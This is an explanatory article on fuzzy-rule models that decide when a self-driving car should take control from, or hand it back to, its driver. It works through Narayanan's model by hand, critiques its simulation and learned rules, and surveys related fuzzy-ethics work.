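# When a self-driving car should hand control back to its driver: fuzzy-rule models of the decision under risk

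## The decision to pass control, and how fuzzy rules work

Most self-driving cars that people can buy drive themselves for only part of a journey. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise steer and control the distance to the vehicle ahead on certain main roads while the driver watches, and the driver does everything else. Until January 2026, Mercedes-Benz also offered a system that let the driver look away in motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 mph. Any such car needs a rule for passing control between software and human. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, so the rule has to determine who should drive over the next few seconds, using sensor data about the road and the little the car can measure about the driver.

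Under a UN regulation, the car gives the driver ten seconds' notice to take over, then stops if the driver doesn't respond. In *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over ...*, the computer scientist Ajit Narayanan (2019) proposed a more ambitious model. It uses fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with vague categories such as "high risk", to turn distance, lane position and speed into a moral verdict on who should have control.

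### Three changes of control

Narayanan's title uses "take over" for something the car does. Researchers who study drivers usually use it for something the human does, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, does the same. The ambiguity matters because control passes between car and driver for different reasons, and a rule that suits one of them can be useless for another.

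In Narayanan's scenario, a person is driving along a multi-lane highway at 50 mph while sensors track the distance to the vehicle in front, the position in the lane and the speed. If the readings point to an accident, the car may take control from the driver. Because this intervention overrides the driver, Narayanan treats it as a moral question as well as a technical one. The danger has to be weighed against the driver's autonomy.

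An intervention in this sense goes further than automatic emergency braking. The field's standard vocabulary, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), excludes emergency braking from driving automation because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. Narayanan's car keeps control after it has acted, so it also needs a rule for giving up control.

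When the gap ahead has reopened and the car is back in the middle of its lane, the car can return control to the person who was driving a short while ago. This hand-back is triggered by low risk and is not urgent. Narayanan wants it to happen out of respect for the driver, "even if the driver does not take back control". However, if the car gives up control without waiting for the driver to take over, nobody is driving.

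The car also hands control back to the driver when its software reaches the limit of what it can do. Liang and colleagues describe the usual sequence. While the car drives itself, the human may be watching a video. When the system meets a situation outside the conditions its designers planned for, it sends a takeover request and starts precautions such as slowing down. The human stops the other activity, works out what is happening on the road and begins to drive. The takeover time is the time from the request until the human starts driving manually. The time budget is how long the car allows for this before it stops driving or reaches the hazard.

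A system limit triggers this request, whatever the level of danger. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. The system can use its map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead to get through a short stretch of faded paint. When the lines disappear for longer, it has to ask the driver to take over, even if the road is empty and the risk is very low. In another of SAE's examples, a radar sensor fails. The car's estimate of risk is then in doubt too, because the broken sensor may have supplied part of it. A car that waited for low risk before it returned control would, in the worst case, keep driving after it had lost the ability to drive.

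### What Levels 2 and 3 require of the driver

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to the roles the system's design gives the human and the machine. The important boundary for a change of control is between Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2 the car handles both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the car's mistakes. The September 2026 edition of SAE International's standard describes this as driver support with "continual driver supervision necessary". Because the driver remains responsible, the car need give little or no warning before its driving support switches off. In one SAE example for Level 1, where the car controls only steering or only speed, a camera fails and the steering assistance shuts down at the same moment that a message appears on the console.

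At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. SAE's 2021 standard illustrates the difference between being ready to respond and watching with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. The driver must also react to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the car makes no request. After making a request, the car must keep driving for at least several seconds. The standard doesn't specify how many seconds a distracted person needs, which has to be determined by experiment.

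A Level 3 system works this way only inside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. One system's domain might be slow, dense motorway traffic in fair weather. Leaving the domain is a common reason for a takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". UNECE, the United Nations body behind the regulation on automated lane keeping, calls it a "transition demand" and requires the car to suspend whatever the driver has been watching on the built-in screens as soon as it issues one.

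If the driver does not respond, or if something fails badly, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a stop. Under the 2021 edition of SAE's standard, a Level 3 car might pull onto a clear hard shoulder if there is one, but otherwise it may halt in its own path. SAE requires the system to reach a stable, stopped state without human help only at Level 4 and above.

### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules

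The simplest rule for any of these decisions would be a list of cut-offs, such as intervening if the speed is above one value and the gap is below another. Fuzzy logic replaces these cut-offs with gradual transitions.

In ordinary set theory, a thing either belongs to a set or does not. If "high-risk speed" means 60 mph and above, then 60 mph is in the set and 59.9 mph is not. Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer and mathematician at Berkeley, dropped this restriction in his 1965 paper "Fuzzy Sets". Membership in a fuzzy set comes in degrees, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The curve that assigns a degree to each measurement is called the membership function.

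Designers often draw the curve as a trapezoid, since four numbers are enough to fix it. The curve rises from 0 at the first number to 1 at the second, stays at 1 until the third, and drops to 0 at the fourth. Narayanan's curves for speed, in miles per hour, are [0, 0, 40, 80] for low risk and [40, 80, 100, 100] for high risk. Where two neighbouring numbers coincide, the curve has a vertical side instead of a slope. Between 40 and 80 mph the two memberships at a speed *v* are therefore

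low(*v*) = (80 − *v*) / 40  and  high(*v*) = (*v* − 40) / 40.

In Narayanan's scenario the car is travelling at 50 mph, a speed that has a membership of 0.75 in "low risk" and 0.25 in "high risk". At 60 mph, the membership is 0.5 in each.

A fuzzy rule puts such categories into an if-then sentence, such as "if distance is high risk and speed is high risk, then taking control is right." The rule's firing strength is the degree to which its conditions hold. When "and" joins the conditions, the standard method, which Narayanan also uses, is to take the lowest membership. If distance is high risk to degree 0.9 and speed to degree 0.25, the rule fires at 0.25. Bringing the car ahead closer would not change the firing strength, because speed has the lower membership. A rule with a firing strength of 0 contributes nothing to the result.

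The second half of the sentence, "taking control is right", is also a fuzzy set, on a scale of verdicts. Several rules may fire at once with different strengths and opposite conclusions, so the model has to merge them. Narayanan follows the method named after Ebrahim Mamdani, an engineer who used fuzzy rules in the 1970s to control a small steam engine. The method clips off any part of a rule's output curve that is higher than the rule's firing strength, then adds together the clipped shapes from all the rules.

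What remains is a lumpy area over the verdict scale, and the car needs a single number. The usual choice is the centroid, the point at which the area would balance if somebody cut it out of card. If *m*(*y*) is the height of the combined shape at verdict *y*, the centroid is

*y*\* = ∫ *y* *m*(*y*) d*y* / ∫ *m*(*y*) d*y*.

Engineers call these stages fuzzification, which turns measurements into memberships; inference, which turns memberships into clipped outputs; and defuzzification, which turns the combined shape into one number. Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022) list these stages in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, for which they built a fuzzy system that divides the steering between driver and car.

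### Speed alone, worked by hand

Speed by itself would be a poor reason to take a car away from its driver, but one input keeps the arithmetic short. Two rules are enough:

- If speed is low risk, leave the driver in control.
- If speed is high risk, intervene.

In this example, the verdict runs from 0 (leave the driver in control) to 10 (intervene), and both output curves are straight lines. "Leave the driver in control" falls from 1 at verdict 0 to 0 at verdict 10, and "intervene" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. The speed curves come from Narayanan's model, but these output lines are simpler than the curves it uses.

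At 60 mph both rules fire at 0.5. The "intervene" line rises to 0.5 at the middle of the scale and then stays flat, and the other line is its mirror image. Each clipped shape has an area of 3.75. Their sum is tent-shaped, with its peak and balance point both at 5.

At 70 mph the high-risk rule fires at 0.75 and the low-risk rule at 0.25. The clipped "intervene" shape now has an area of 4.69 and balances at 6.5, while the other has an area of 2.19 and balances at 4.40. The centroid of the whole is the average of those two balance points, weighted by area:

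(4.69 × 6.5 + 2.19 × 4.40) / (4.69 + 2.19) = 5.83.

With these shapes, the integrals give an output of 5 + (*v* − 60)/12 between 40 and 80 mph, so each extra mile per hour adds a twelfth of a point. The table compares this formula with a sharp rule that intervenes at 60 mph and above.

| Speed (mph) | Low risk | High risk | Fuzzy verdict | Sharp rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 3.33 | leave |
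| 50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.17 | leave |
| 59 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 4.92 | leave |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.00 | intervene |
| 61 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 5.08 | intervene |
| 70 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5.83 | intervene |
| 80 | 0 | 1 | 6.67 | intervene |

The sharp rule gives the same answer at 61 and 80 mph but opposite answers at 59 and 61, so a speedometer error of 1 mph can change who drives. The fuzzy rule's output changes by 0.16 between 59 and 61 mph, which seems to better reflect how little the situation has changed.

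The verdict never comes near either end of its scale, however. At 80 mph only one rule fires, at full strength, but the result is only 6.67, because a right-angled triangle balances a third of the way along its base from its tall side. So 6.67 is the strongest call for intervention that this pair of rules can produce, even though it looks moderate.

A bigger problem is that a car either intervenes or doesn't, even when the verdict is a number like 5.08. The designer therefore has to choose the verdict at which it acts. If that threshold is 5, the fuzzy system in this example intervenes at exactly 60 mph, just as the sharp rule does, because the cut-off has only moved from the input to the output. A smooth output helps when the action itself comes in degrees, such as the force a motor applies to the steering wheel, or when the designer sets aside a middle band of verdicts in which the car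 only warns the driver.

### Why engineers use fuzzy rules

Marcano and colleagues give several reasons for choosing fuzzy logic. A driver's behaviour is hard to capture in conventional equations, and if-then rules can express an expert's knowledge of a situation in nearly the expert's own words. They found the rules easy to implement and intuitive to tune. They also wanted a system that people could inspect, unlike deep learning, which they call a kind of black box. And since their system outputs the strength of a steering correction, they could use a gradual change of authority between driver and car. Narayanan values fuzzy logic because it copes with inexact or partial sensor data and lets the car give reasons for its decisions.

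These are real advantages, but mostly only the wording of the rules is easy to read. Anyone can understand and dispute "If speed is high risk, intervene." It is harder to argue about the 40 and the 80, or about how the outputs are merged. One common variant of Mamdani's method keeps the higher of the two clipped curves at each point instead of adding them. At 70 mph, that variant gives a result of 6.15 and addition gives 5.83, even though the rules are worded the same way.

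### Membership is not probability

A membership of 0.5 in "high risk" measures how well a situation fits that phrase, not how likely an event is, such as a crash in the next minute. If a perfect speedometer shows that a driver is doing exactly 60 mph, the speed is certain, but it can still have a membership of 0.5 because the phrase is vague.

Records of enough cars could disprove an engineer's claim that one car in a million at 60 mph on a given road will crash within the minute. But no crash record could disprove the 0.5, because it follows from the choice to start the slope at 40 and end it at 80. Narayanan says he chose all his parameters for demonstration and leaves it to designers to find suitable ones.

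Memberships also combine differently from probabilities. If three independent hazards each have a probability of 0.5, the chance that all three occur is 0.125, whereas three memberships of 0.5 joined by "and" give 0.5. Nor do memberships have to add up to 1, as the probabilities of crashing and not crashing must. Narayanan's two speed curves happen to add up to 1, which makes them easy to mistake for probabilities, but on his lane curves a reading of 8 belongs completely to both low risk and high risk.

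To judge whether the car should override a competent driver, a designer would want to know the chance of a crash with the human driving, the chance with the car driving, and the harm in each case. A fuzzy verdict gives a degree of membership, which is not a probability, so it cannot replace either chance. An engineer could estimate a probability for each verdict value by logging the verdicts of a large fleet and counting how often a crash or near miss followed. Those probabilities would come from the recorded outcomes, with the verdict used only to look them up.

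## A fuzzy reasoner that judges distance, lane position and speed

Narayanan holds that a fuzzy system's numerical output can be a moral judgement. He starts by objecting to the usual way of giving a machine ethics, which is to write rules into its program. He argues that a car that avoids a pedestrian only because its program forbids killing pedestrians has made no decision of its own, which makes it hard to call the car autonomous or intelligent. A flat prohibition also has no exceptions, so it cannot guide the car when every available action will hurt somebody.

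Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, asks whether the four deaths in crashes of partly self-driving cars up to 2018 happened because the cars followed their instructions blindly, with no representation of harm. This is the weakest part of his case. By his own account, a Tesla in one of those crashes failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. An ethical reasoner using the same camera would not have detected any danger. Narayanan accepts that a machine cannot decide about something it has not sensed.

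Training a machine on examples avoids fixed rules, but the machine can pick up prejudices in the examples, and it is hard to give reasons for what a neural network has learned. Narayanan therefore proposes a few general principles that nobody would dispute and has the machine determine how to apply them as the traffic changes.

The closest earlier work Narayanan discusses is by Susan Anderson and Michael Anderson, whose method uses example cases to learn when a car should take control from its driver. The method describes each case by features that are present or absent. Narayanan objects that respect for the driver's autonomy matters more at some moments than at others, which a yes-or-no feature can't express. He also finds it unclear how the method would handle missing or inexact values. Fuzzy sets can express degrees, but his rules still need a reading from all three sensors.

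### Two reasoners and a controller

In his scenario of a person driving at 50 mph, Narayanan separates the technical question of which sensor readings should trigger an intervention from the ethical question of when the car may override the driver.

He then splits the ethical question between two fuzzy systems. The right/wrong reasoner evaluates an action by the duties that apply to it, as in deontology. The good/bad reasoner evaluates the action by its consequences, specifically its effect on the driver's autonomy. Both receive the same three readings, and each produces a verdict from 1 to 10.

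A third fuzzy system, which Narayanan calls the virtuous meta-ethical controller, combines the two verdicts. The name comes from virtue ethics, which asks whether an action shows good character. In the version he uses, a good character trait is one that helps a thing fulfil its function. The controller's function is to take both duty and consequences into account, so it is virtuous if it does that well.

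Each of the three units has two principles.

Right/wrong reasoner:

- If distance, lane and speed are all low risk, taking control is wrong.
- If distance, lane and speed are all high risk, taking control is right.

Good/bad reasoner:

- If distance, lane and speed are all low risk, taking control is bad.
- If distance, lane and speed are all high risk, taking control is good.

Controller:

- If taking control is right and good, the virtuous action is to take control.
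- If taking control is wrong and bad, the virtuous action is not to take control.

These six sentences are the car's only moral instructions. Narayanan reasonably calls them minimal and uncontroversial. Few people would want a car to override a driver who is going slowly in the middle of the lane, far from other traffic, or to do nothing about one who is going fast, too close and drifting over the line. The principles describe only these extremes, so the membership curves have to determine what happens in between.

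Narayanan argues that designers have to give the machine something to start with, but do not have to foresee every situation. This is his answer to the possible objection that six principles written by a programmer are hard-wired too. In his 2023 review, he compares this to the way adults teach children moral reasoning.

### The curves and their scales

A supplement to the 2019 paper lists the parameters of every curve. In the table below, four bracketed numbers define a trapezoid, and two define a smooth curve that falls (Z) or rises (S) between them.

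| Variable | Lower curve | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, input to both reasoners | low risk [0, 0, 5, 6] | high risk [5, 6, 10, 10] |
| Lane, input to both reasoners | low risk [0, 0, 8, 9] | high risk [7, 8, 10, 10] |
| Speed in mph, input to both reasoners | low risk [0, 0, 40, 80] | high risk [40, 80, 100, 100] |
| Right/wrong verdict | wrong, Z [7, 10] | right, S [4, 7] |
| Good/bad verdict | bad, Z [4, 8] | good, S [2, 6] |
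| Right/wrong verdict as the controller reads it | don't take control, Z [1, 10] | take control, S [1, 10] |
| Good/bad verdict as the controller reads it | don't take control, [0, 0, 5, 6] | take control, [5, 6, 10, 10] |
| Controller's verdict | don't take control, Z [5.5, 10] | take control, S [1, 5.5] |

For the good/bad reasoner, the supplement ends the high-risk speed curve with "100, 10", which must be a misprint for 100, 100.

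Narayanan built the model in MATLAB, and MathWorks' *zmf*, a page of that program's documentation, gives the formula for the falling curve. Between its two parameters *a* and *b*, the curve is

1 − 2((*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*))² up to the midpoint, and 2((*x* − *b*)/(*b* − *a*))² after it.

It has the value 1 below *a*, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0 above *b*. The rising curve is the same shape turned round.

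Speed is in miles per hour, but the distance and lane readings are risk scores from 1 to 10. A distance reading of 10 means that the car is dangerously close to the vehicle ahead. A lane reading of 10 means that the car is at the edge of its lane, and a low reading means that it is near the middle. Measurements in metres therefore have to be converted into risk scores before the fuzzy reasoning starts, and Narayanan does not specify how. A car takes one second to cover a 31-metre gap at 70 mph and three and a half seconds at 20 mph, so a sensible distance score would already depend on speed.

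According to the paper's text, the two reasoners have different membership parameters, but in the supplement their input curves are identical and only their output curves differ. The rules' conditions are also identical, so corresponding rules in the two reasoners always fire at the same strength. The good/bad reasoner has no separate information about the driver's autonomy.

These are Narayanan's demonstration values, and he would let the designers of a real car change the variables and principles as well.

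### Three readings worked by hand

Suppose a driver is going 50 mph, much too close to the vehicle ahead (distance reading 8) and near the edge of the lane (lane reading 9). Distance and lane are high risk to degree 1, and speed is high risk to degree 0.25. The lowest of these degrees is 0.25, so the high-risk principle fires at 0.25 in each reasoner. The low-risk principle fires at 0 because the distance is not low risk at all.

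The right/wrong reasoner clips its "right" curve at a height of 0.25 and outputs the balance point of the remaining shape, 7.35. The good/bad reasoner does the same with its "good" curve and outputs 6.46.

The controller takes these verdicts as inputs. A right/wrong verdict of 7.35 belongs to its "take control" curve to degree 0.83, and a good/bad verdict of 6.46 belongs fully to the matching curve. The principle for taking control fires at the lower of these two degrees, 0.83, and the opposite principle does not fire. The clipped output has its centroid at 6.44. Narayanan treats 6 and above as a decision to take control, so the car intervenes.

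| Distance, lane, speed | Principle that fires | Right/wrong | Good/bad | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 30 mph | low risk, at 1 | 4.78 | 3.57 | 4.67 |
| 8, 9, 50 mph | high risk, at 0.25 | 7.35 | 6.46 | 6.44 |
| 8, 9, 75 mph | high risk, at 0.875 | 7.65 | 6.87 | 6.47 |

Going from 50 to 75 mph multiplies the firing strength by three and a half, but the controller's output rises by only 0.03. The centroid method causes this, because clipping a curve lower flattens the shape but barely moves its balance point. Even when all three risks are at their highest, the output reaches only about 6.5 on a scale that runs to 10. The output therefore loses most of the information about how dangerous the situation is.

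### The simulation

Narayanan tested the model on three artificial signals lasting 10 units of time, not on recorded driving or in a driving simulator. The speed signal went through one cycle between 0 and 100 mph, the lane signal through two cycles between 1 and 10, and the distance signal through four cycles over the same range. Because the cycles differed in length, the test covered different combinations of high and low risks.

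The run produced 308 samples. The controller's output changed in steps, with long flat stretches, and Narayanan used the steps to divide the samples into three classes.

| Class | Controller's verdict | Meaning | Samples | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 5 | no virtuous reason to take control | 227 (73.7%) | 4.69 |
| 1 | 5 to 5.99 | grey state | 20 (6.5%) | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6 and above | taking control is virtuous | 61 (19.8%) | 6.48 |

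The averages are close to the values calculated by hand above, which suggests that the supplement describes the model Narayanan ran. Class 2 appeared early in the run, when all three signals were high. Narayanan sees mitigating circumstances in the grey state, such as a low risk of leaving the lane.

The percentages are shares of samples, not of driving time. The software took more samples when the output was changing quickly and fewer when it was steady, so a brief transition can contribute more data than a long calm stretch. The signals also follow fixed cycles regardless of the controller's decision, so reaching class 2 doesn't make a car brake or a gap open up. The simulation shows how the decision responds to a sequence of readings, but it can't show whether an intervention would have made anybody safer.

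### Rules the machine learns from itself

In the most original part of the proposal, Narayanan gave the 308 samples to learning algorithms, which worked out rules for the three classes. He calls the approach "autometric" because the reasoner generates its own numerical data for learning moral rules. No human has to collect or label examples, so human prejudice is less likely to get into them. He suggests the car could then use these rules as a benchmark, vary its own membership curves and measure what changes.

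His main algorithm was Brent Martin's NNge, which merges neighbouring examples of the same class into boxes. Martin notes in his documentation for *NNge* that each box can be read as an if-then rule. In *Instance-based learning*, Martin (1995) found that merging examples this way made nearest-neighbour classification faster and more accurate on standard datasets.

NNge classified all 308 samples correctly with three rules, which Narayanan calls virtuous moral rules (VMRs). A sample must satisfy every condition in a column.

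| Condition | VMR1: class 0 | VMR2: class 1 | VMR3: class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.0 to 6.0 | 0.48 to 9.86 | 5.0 to 10.0 |
| Lane | 0.0 to 8.25 | any | 8.04 to 10.0 |
| Speed (mph) | 0.0 to 79.9 | any | 66.1 to 85.4 |
| Good/bad verdict | 4.75 to 5.46 | exactly 5.5 | 7.03 to 7.73 |
| Right/wrong verdict | 3.54 to 4.47 | exactly 5.5 | 6.04 to 6.97 |

In VMR2, both verdicts are exactly 5.5, the middle of the scale, which a reasoner outputs by default when neither of its principles applies.

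Under the model, an intervention is justified at any speed above 40 mph when the distance and lane risks are high, because the high-risk principle then fires at least weakly. The hand calculation shows this at 50 mph. Narayanan sums up VMR3 more narrowly, saying that the car is justified in taking control above 66 mph when the distance reading is at least 5 and the lane reading at least 8. But 66.1 mph is just the slowest speed among the 61 samples in class 2. Narayanan notes that the upper limits in VMR3 reflect the sampled data and can be ignored, and the same is true of this lower limit.

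The sensor ranges also overlap. A distance reading of 5.9, a lane reading of 8.2 and a speed of 79 mph fit both VMR1 and VMR3, which give opposite advice. Only the two verdicts from the fuzzy reasoners distinguish these rules, so the car cannot rely on the sensor ranges alone.

The last two rows of the rules also disagree with the curves in the supplement. When every risk is fully low, the curves give a right/wrong verdict of 4.78 and a good/bad verdict of 3.57. The lowest values in VMR1 are nearly the same but reversed, with 4.75 for good/bad and 3.54 for right/wrong. The highest values in VMR3 are reversed in the same way. The small differences arise because MATLAB approximates each curve with a finite number of points. Most likely, the labels of the two verdicts were swapped when Narayanan exported the data. The classes don't depend on the labels, but any claim about whether duty or consequences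 had more influence does.

He makes two such claims, and they conflict. A cluster analysis, which groups series of numbers by how close together they lie, put the controller's output nearer to the right/wrong verdict (a distance of 104.47) than to the good/bad verdict (137.93). He concludes that this model leans towards duty, and suggests that a robot nursing elderly people could have curves that lean towards autonomy instead. A linear regression, however, gave the larger weight to the good/bad verdict:

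controller = 2.208 + 0.67 × good/bad + 0.22 × right/wrong + 0.17 × lane + 0.059 × speed − 0.09 × distance.

The regression accounts for 97% of the variance in the controller's output, but the equation as printed can't predict that output. In the grey state, where both verdicts are 5.5, it gives at least 6.2 whatever the sensors read, while the true average is 5.50. The weights may be standardised coefficients, which are meant for comparing variables, printed next to an ordinary constant. In any case, neither method can show which verdict matters more, because the two reasoners apply the same conditions to the same inputs and their verdicts rise and fall together.

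Narayanan also trained small neural networks on the data. One with three hidden units learned every sample in classes 0 and 2 but put all 20 grey samples into class 2, which would mean taking control in every doubtful case. A network with four hidden units learned all 308 samples. He then used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a learner on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth, until every sample has been tested once. The larger network scored 95.13%, and all 15 of its errors were in the grey class. Ten times as much training raised the score to 98.43%. NNge scored 100% in the same test.

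Such scores are less impressive than they look because the controller calculates its output only from the right/wrong and good/bad verdicts, and the learning algorithms received both verdicts as inputs. The algorithms therefore had to rediscover a fixed formula from its own inputs. Cross-validation shows that NNge recovered the model's classes reliably, but it doesn't test whether a driver, a passenger or an ethicist would agree with them.

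The claim about prejudice needs a similar qualification. No human labelled the 308 samples, but every label follows from curves that a person chose. If the high-risk speed curve started at 30 mph instead of 40, the machine would generate different data and learn different rules, with the same perfect score. Narayanan acknowledges that the first principles and curves are human input, and says that his method minimises the danger of bias. But it mainly gathers the human choices in a short table, where other people can at least find them and argue about them.

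### Returning control to the driver

Narayanan derives a rule for hand-back from the same material. VMR1 describes the conditions in which there is no virtuous reason to take control. His rule is that if those conditions hold now and the previous state was not class 0, it is ethical for the car to hand control back.

Suppose the car has intervened at 75 mph. It brakes until the gap reopens and steers back to the middle of the lane, so the distance reading falls to 2, the lane reading to 3 and the speed to 60 mph. The low-risk rules now fire at 0.5, and the controller's output is 4.70. This moves the car from class 1 or 2 to class 0, so it returns control to the driver.

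The grey class could make control less likely to switch back and forth with small changes in the readings. The car would intervene only at 6 and above, return control only below 5, and otherwise leave control where it was. A thermostat uses the same kind of gap to avoid switching a boiler on and off every few seconds. Narayanan doesn't say what the car should do in the grey state, but this arrangement would fit his classes.

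He gives the idea only a paragraph and leaves a lot open. The car can hand control back at 79 mph, because the verdict at that speed is 4.76 when the other two readings are low. The rule applies only at the moment of change, because one sample later the previous state is also class 0. A driver who needs several seconds to respond would miss that moment. All three inputs describe the car and the road, so the rule returns control because the danger has passed, without checking whether the driver has noticed, has hands on the wheel or is conscious. If the car drifted towards the edge of its lane because the driver fell asleep, the rule would hand control back to the sleeping driver as soon as the car was in the middle again.

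The simulation provides no evidence on any of this, because nobody in it takes or gives up control. Narayanan's hand-back rule is an interpretation of a learned rule, and he reports no test of it.

### Connecting the reasoner to the car

A self-driving car's control system, which steers and brakes, has many more than three sensors and reads them much faster than an ethical reasoner would need to. Narayanan therefore keeps the reasoner separate from the control system and describes three ways of coupling them.

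With zero coupling, the reasoner records a moral verdict on what the car is doing but has no effect on the car. This is the least risky way to start, since a bad verdict can't hurt anybody. Engineers can study the record afterwards and compare the verdicts with crashes and near misses.

With parallel coupling, the reasoner and the control system work side by side, and the car combines their outputs "in some way" before it acts. Narayanan doesn't say how, but the method matters because it determines whether an intervention goes ahead when the control system recommends it and the reasoner recommends against it.

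With serial coupling, the reasoner takes the control system's decision as an input, and the car can't act without the reasoner's ethical approval. The car therefore depends on the reasoner's speed and on how it handles doubtful cases. If a verdict of 5.5 doesn't count as approval, the grey state could block an urgent intervention. If it does count, the car could act on a doubtful verdict. The six principles would also need to change, because none of them includes the control system's decision.

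According to Narayanan, the choice depends on the context in which a machine works. He thinks machines that could harm people may one day be required to have an ethical component, coupled in parallel or in series.

### Later work

The 2019 paper also adapts the architecture to a car that must either hit a child or swerve into an adult. Narayanan's 2023 review lists two follow-up papers, one on ethical judgement in control systems for autonomous vehicles and the other on whether lethal autonomous robots can learn ethics. The review describes simulations that generate a thousand sample cases, from which a car or a battlefield drone could learn rules for situations that the cases did not include.

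The review also suggests adding two levels to SAE International's scale of driving automation, adapted for robots. At the proposed Level 6, a fully automated machine would have a sense of when it is right to act independently, and would hand control back to a human "in case of moral indecision". At Level 7 it would decide everything itself. The Level 6 proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2019 hand-back rule, which returns control when the verdict is clear and the risk is low. A machine that returns control when it is undecided might do so in the grey state, in the middle of a difficult situation. Narayanan does recognise the danger of bad timing, and says in the review that a system which makes a reasoned decision deserves more trust than one which hands control back when the driver no longer has time to react.

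Other researchers have cited the model but have not developed it further for road use. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, group it with studies that model ethical risk without defuzzification or a concrete decision. This is not quite fair, because Narayanan defuzzifies with the centroid method and produces a number. But their broader conclusion, that nobody has yet fully implemented and validated a fuzzy system for ethical decisions, also applies to his model.

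Assadi and Inverardi's own example is a care robot whose user is undressed and asks it to open the curtains. The robot estimates the user's distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It keeps the curtains closed to protect the user's privacy unless the distress score is above 0.6. Like Narayanan's car, the robot uses a cut-off, which Assadi and Inverardi set at the point where the "high distress" region begins to dominate the output. They illustrate the method with this one case and don't report a trial with patients.

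Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, provide a procedure for finding mistakes in a set of fuzzy ethical rules. Narayanan's model, which their work does not build on, has no such procedure. In their example, a patient refuses medicine, and a care robot must choose whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition at three levels each, and the rules assign a level of risk to each of the nine combinations.

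Dyoub and Lisi turn the rules into a network that shows which conclusions can follow from which inputs, then search it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. They found none in their example. But when they compared it with a reference model of medical experts' judgement, they found that the rules left out the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. After they added these, the system still failed one of two test cases, because the experts' model required a strength of more than 0.70 for "try again later" and the rules produced 0.64.

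The search for missing rules would be a hard test for Narayanan's reasoners. Three inputs, each with two levels of risk, make eight combinations, and each reasoner has a principle for only two of them.

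## What the fuzzy reasoner does when only some risks are high

The principles in Narayanan's two reasoners describe only cars whose readings are all low risk or all high risk, but bad driving often mixes the two. The results below are new calculations that apply the curves from his supplement to readings his paper doesn't discuss. They merge the clipped shapes by adding them, as he describes.

### Ninety miles an hour, close behind another car

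Suppose a driver is traveling at 90 mph in the middle of the lane and is almost touching the vehicle ahead. The distance reading is 10 and the lane reading is 5.

| Reading | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Lane 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed 90 mph | 0 | 1 |

The low-risk principle fires at 0 because neither the distance nor the speed is low risk. The high-risk principle also fires at 0 because the lane position isn't high risk at all. Both output curves are clipped to zero height, so the combined shape has no area and the centroid formula divides zero by zero.

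When no rule fires, the software sets the output to the mean of its range, according to *Fuzzy Logic Controller*, MathWorks' manual page for the component that runs fuzzy rules in a simulation. The verdict scale runs from 1 to 10, so both reasoners return 5.5 for this driver. VMR2, the learned rule for the grey state, contains these same two values.

The controller receives the two verdicts of 5.5, which lie halfway along all of its input curves, so both of its principles fire at 0.5. Its output curves are symmetric around 5.5, so the result is also 5.5. Narayanan reports the same average for the grey class.

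The "grey" verdict on this driver is therefore the software's default, not a moral judgement. The car has the low lane risk that Narayanan counts as a mitigating circumstance, but the model has no principle for weighing it against the short gap. A car at the edge of its lane with an empty road ahead also gets exactly 5.5, whatever its speed.

With other software, the same rules would give a different result. According to NI's *Undefined Input Term Intervals*, from the manual for the LabVIEW engineering software, designers must specify an output for situations that no rule covers. They can choose to keep the previous output, in which case the output for the tailgating driver would be low after a period of safe driving and high after a period of dangerous driving. In the fuzzylite programming library, described in *OutputVariable*, the output is "not a number" unless the designer sets a default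 or keeps the previous value.

MATLAB issues a warning when no rule fires. Older releases printed a message instead, according to the version history in MathWorks' *evalfis*, the page on the function that evaluates fuzzy rules. A designer can turn the warning into an error, as MathWorks' *evalfisOptions* explains. That seems the better setting while a car's ethical reasoner is in development, because the test would stop at the first reading that no rule covers.

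### How much of the input space has no rule

*Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) gives a formal way to measure the gap in the rules' coverage. It defines a rule's support as the set of inputs for which all the rule's conditions have memberships above 0. The rules together cover the union of their supports, which may be smaller than the whole input space.

In this model each support is a box. The low-risk principle fires at least weakly when distance is below 6, lane is below 9 and speed is below 80 mph. The high-risk principle needs distance above 5, lane above 7 and speed above 40 mph. If distance and lane are spread evenly from 1 to 10, and speed from 0 to 100 mph, the shares are:

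- low-risk principle: 5/9 × 8/9 × 0.8 = 39.5%
- high-risk principle: 5/9 × 3/9 × 0.6 = 11.1%
- both at once: 1/9 × 2/9 × 0.4 = 1.0%

The two principles together cover 39.5 + 11.1 − 1.0 = 49.6% of the space, which leaves 50.4% with no rule. They apply to only two of the eight combinations of high and low risk, but cover more than a quarter of the space, mostly because a lane reading counts as low risk up to almost 9.

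The share of real driving time without a rule could be far smaller than this, because most cars spend most of their time at a reasonable distance from other traffic and near the middle of the lane. But the gap includes every case of tailgating by a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane, which is not unusual.

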